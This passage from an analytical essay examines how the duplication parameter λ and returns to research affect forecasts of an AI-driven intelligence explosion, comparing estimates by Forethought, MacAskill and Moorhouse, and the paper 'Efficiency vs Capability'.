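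In Forethought's example, two researchers write twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1. If λ were 0.6, doubling the researchers would produce only 1.52 times as many papers. Each doubling would take 1% less time than the last, and progress would take 16 years to become infinite, rather than eight months. At λ = 0.5, each doubling would take 6% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. The example fixes the number of papers in advance, so lowering λ doesn't bring a matching reduction in difficulty.

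The argument also fails if λ falls as the workforce grows. Suppose the record gives r = 1.2, with λ at 0.6, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. Adding AI researchers then lowers λ to 0.3, the value Greenblatt and Lifland suggest for growth to 200,000 workers. The difficulty of the research hasn't changed, so β is still 0.25, but r falls to 0.6 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. At these values of α and β, acceleration stops once λ falls below 0.5. Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers is a more extreme case, because λ falls to 0 until better coordination tools raise the ceiling.

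Growth in computing can also make r depend on λ. Suppose that software has doubled four times a year while the number of researchers doubled once a year and computing for experiments doubled twice, and that α is 0.5. If λ applies to the whole research input, it cancels out as before and r is 1.33. But if λ applies only to the number of researchers, a lower λ means that a larger share of past progress came from growth in computing, and that share disappears once computing stops growing. r is then still 1.33 if λ is 1, but only 0.92 if λ is 0.6.

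The choice between the two versions of the formula matters more than it seems. Forethought applies λ to the whole input and separately lowers r from about 4 to 3 because computing would no longer grow. It chose the size of that reduction by judgement rather than calculating it from λ. A forecaster who thinks that duplication affects people but not computers would have reason to lower r further.

### A century of progress in a decade

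MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast doesn't depend on AI research accelerating itself. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows about fivefold a year because AI keeps becoming cheaper and more capable.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for research in the economy as a whole. These values give a low r, about 0.31, so lasting progress requires a great deal of extra effort, and λ determines how soon that effort produces results. The paper reports more than 300 years' worth of progress in a decade, while solving the same equation with continuous growth gives about 280. If we lower λ and adjust β so that r still fits the historical record, the decade brings about 175 years' worth at λ = 0.4, 117 at λ = 0.3 and 58 at λ = 0.2. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore fails if λ is below about 0.27.

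Values that low are possible. They lie within the 0.2 to 0.8 range that the patent and productivity statistics support, and the local exponent could fall further during a ten-million-fold increase in effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that λ for AI researchers is closer to 1 than their 0.75, since AI researchers needn't become less able as their number grows. A λ near 1 would raise their forecast only a little, to about 310 years' worth on the same continuous calculation, because growing difficulty is already the main limit when λ is high.

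### Counting better researchers as more researchers

Better software can let AI researchers run on less compute, work faster or be more capable. Models with a single measure of software have to convert these improvements into a common unit. Forethought uses the number of copies, so it counts software as having doubled when the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or when another improvement speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

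The conversion has a large effect on r. Forethought starts with an estimate of 1.4, based on the training efficiency of image-recognition programs. It doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training can also produce more capable models. For the size of this adjustment, it cites small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Better prompting, tools and training after the main run raise r to about 4. Forethought then lowers it to 1.2 to account for fixed computing and worsening returns. Without the doubling, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow after the first jump instead of accelerating.

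As a check, Forethought estimates r for improvements that only reduce the computing needed to run AI systems, and gets 1 to 2. But this estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed computing. If those reductions apply equally to both estimates, this one falls to about 0.4 to 0.8. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on how many copies an improvement in ability is worth.

λ enters that conversion too. An AI researcher who makes progress ten times as fast as an ordinary one is worth 46 ordinary researchers if λ is 0.6 and 316 if λ is 0.4, because a low λ makes extra copies less useful. For the same reason, it makes improvements in speed count for more. Suppose r is 0.9 for improvements that only add copies. If each doubling of software instead brings 2^0.75 times as many copies, each thinking 2^0.25 times as fast, r becomes

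0.9 × (0.75 + 0.25 ÷ λ)

This is 0.9 at λ = 1, 1.05 at λ = 0.6 and 1.24 at λ = 0.4. Here a lower λ makes an explosion more likely because some of the gain from better AI comes as increased speed, as Davidson told Greenblatt.

Over a long explosion, whether AI researchers become more numerous, faster or more able may matter more than the total size of the improvement. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective computing, roughly six years of recent progress, might bring 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking 4 times as fast and considerably more able. At λ = 0.6, the extra researchers are equivalent to a 63-fold increase in speed, far more than the fourfold gain from faster thinking. If λ is 0.2 instead, the extra researchers and the faster thinking contribute equally, and greater ability might contribute more than either.

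#### Can enough ordinary researchers replace a great one?

*Efficiency vs Capability* objects to treating greater ability as equivalent to any number of extra copies. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. A thousand students might never think of the experiment he would try first, and they might not recognise its importance if one of them suggested it.

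This objection need not undermine a model that uses the conversion only for small steps. Suppose making every researcher slightly more able speeds up progress 1.5 times, as much as tripling their number would. After ten such steps, the model has 59,000 times as many copies. That would be absurd as a count of actual researchers, but the model uses it only to calculate how much faster progress is, and the result is 1.5^10, or about 58 times. This is right if each step in ability speeds up progress as much as the last, even if no number of ordinary researchers could achieve the same.

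So the conversion is accurate only if two errors cancel out. The model overestimates what enormous numbers of copies could do, and it treats gains in ability as if they were extra copies. Nobody knows whether the errors are the same size, because all the evidence about ability comes from people. Each step up in ability might add more to research beyond the human range, since an AI system that understood the whole scientific literature could make discoveries that no human could. It might also add less, if even brilliant researchers had to wait for the same experiments.

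*Efficiency vs Capability* avoids part of the problem by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task that none of them can do, so an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Both do at the paper's central estimates, where the return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, against a threshold of 1. Both improve fast enough in 49% of the simulations, though the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. It adds that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, draws the same distinction but measures the overall response of progress to research, which requires fewer assumptions but makes less use of historical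 data.

The paper still uses the old conversion within each task. An AI system that does a task superbly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost, so better judgement about which research to pursue counts only as a gain in efficiency. The paper acknowledges that it therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems with better research judgement than any human.
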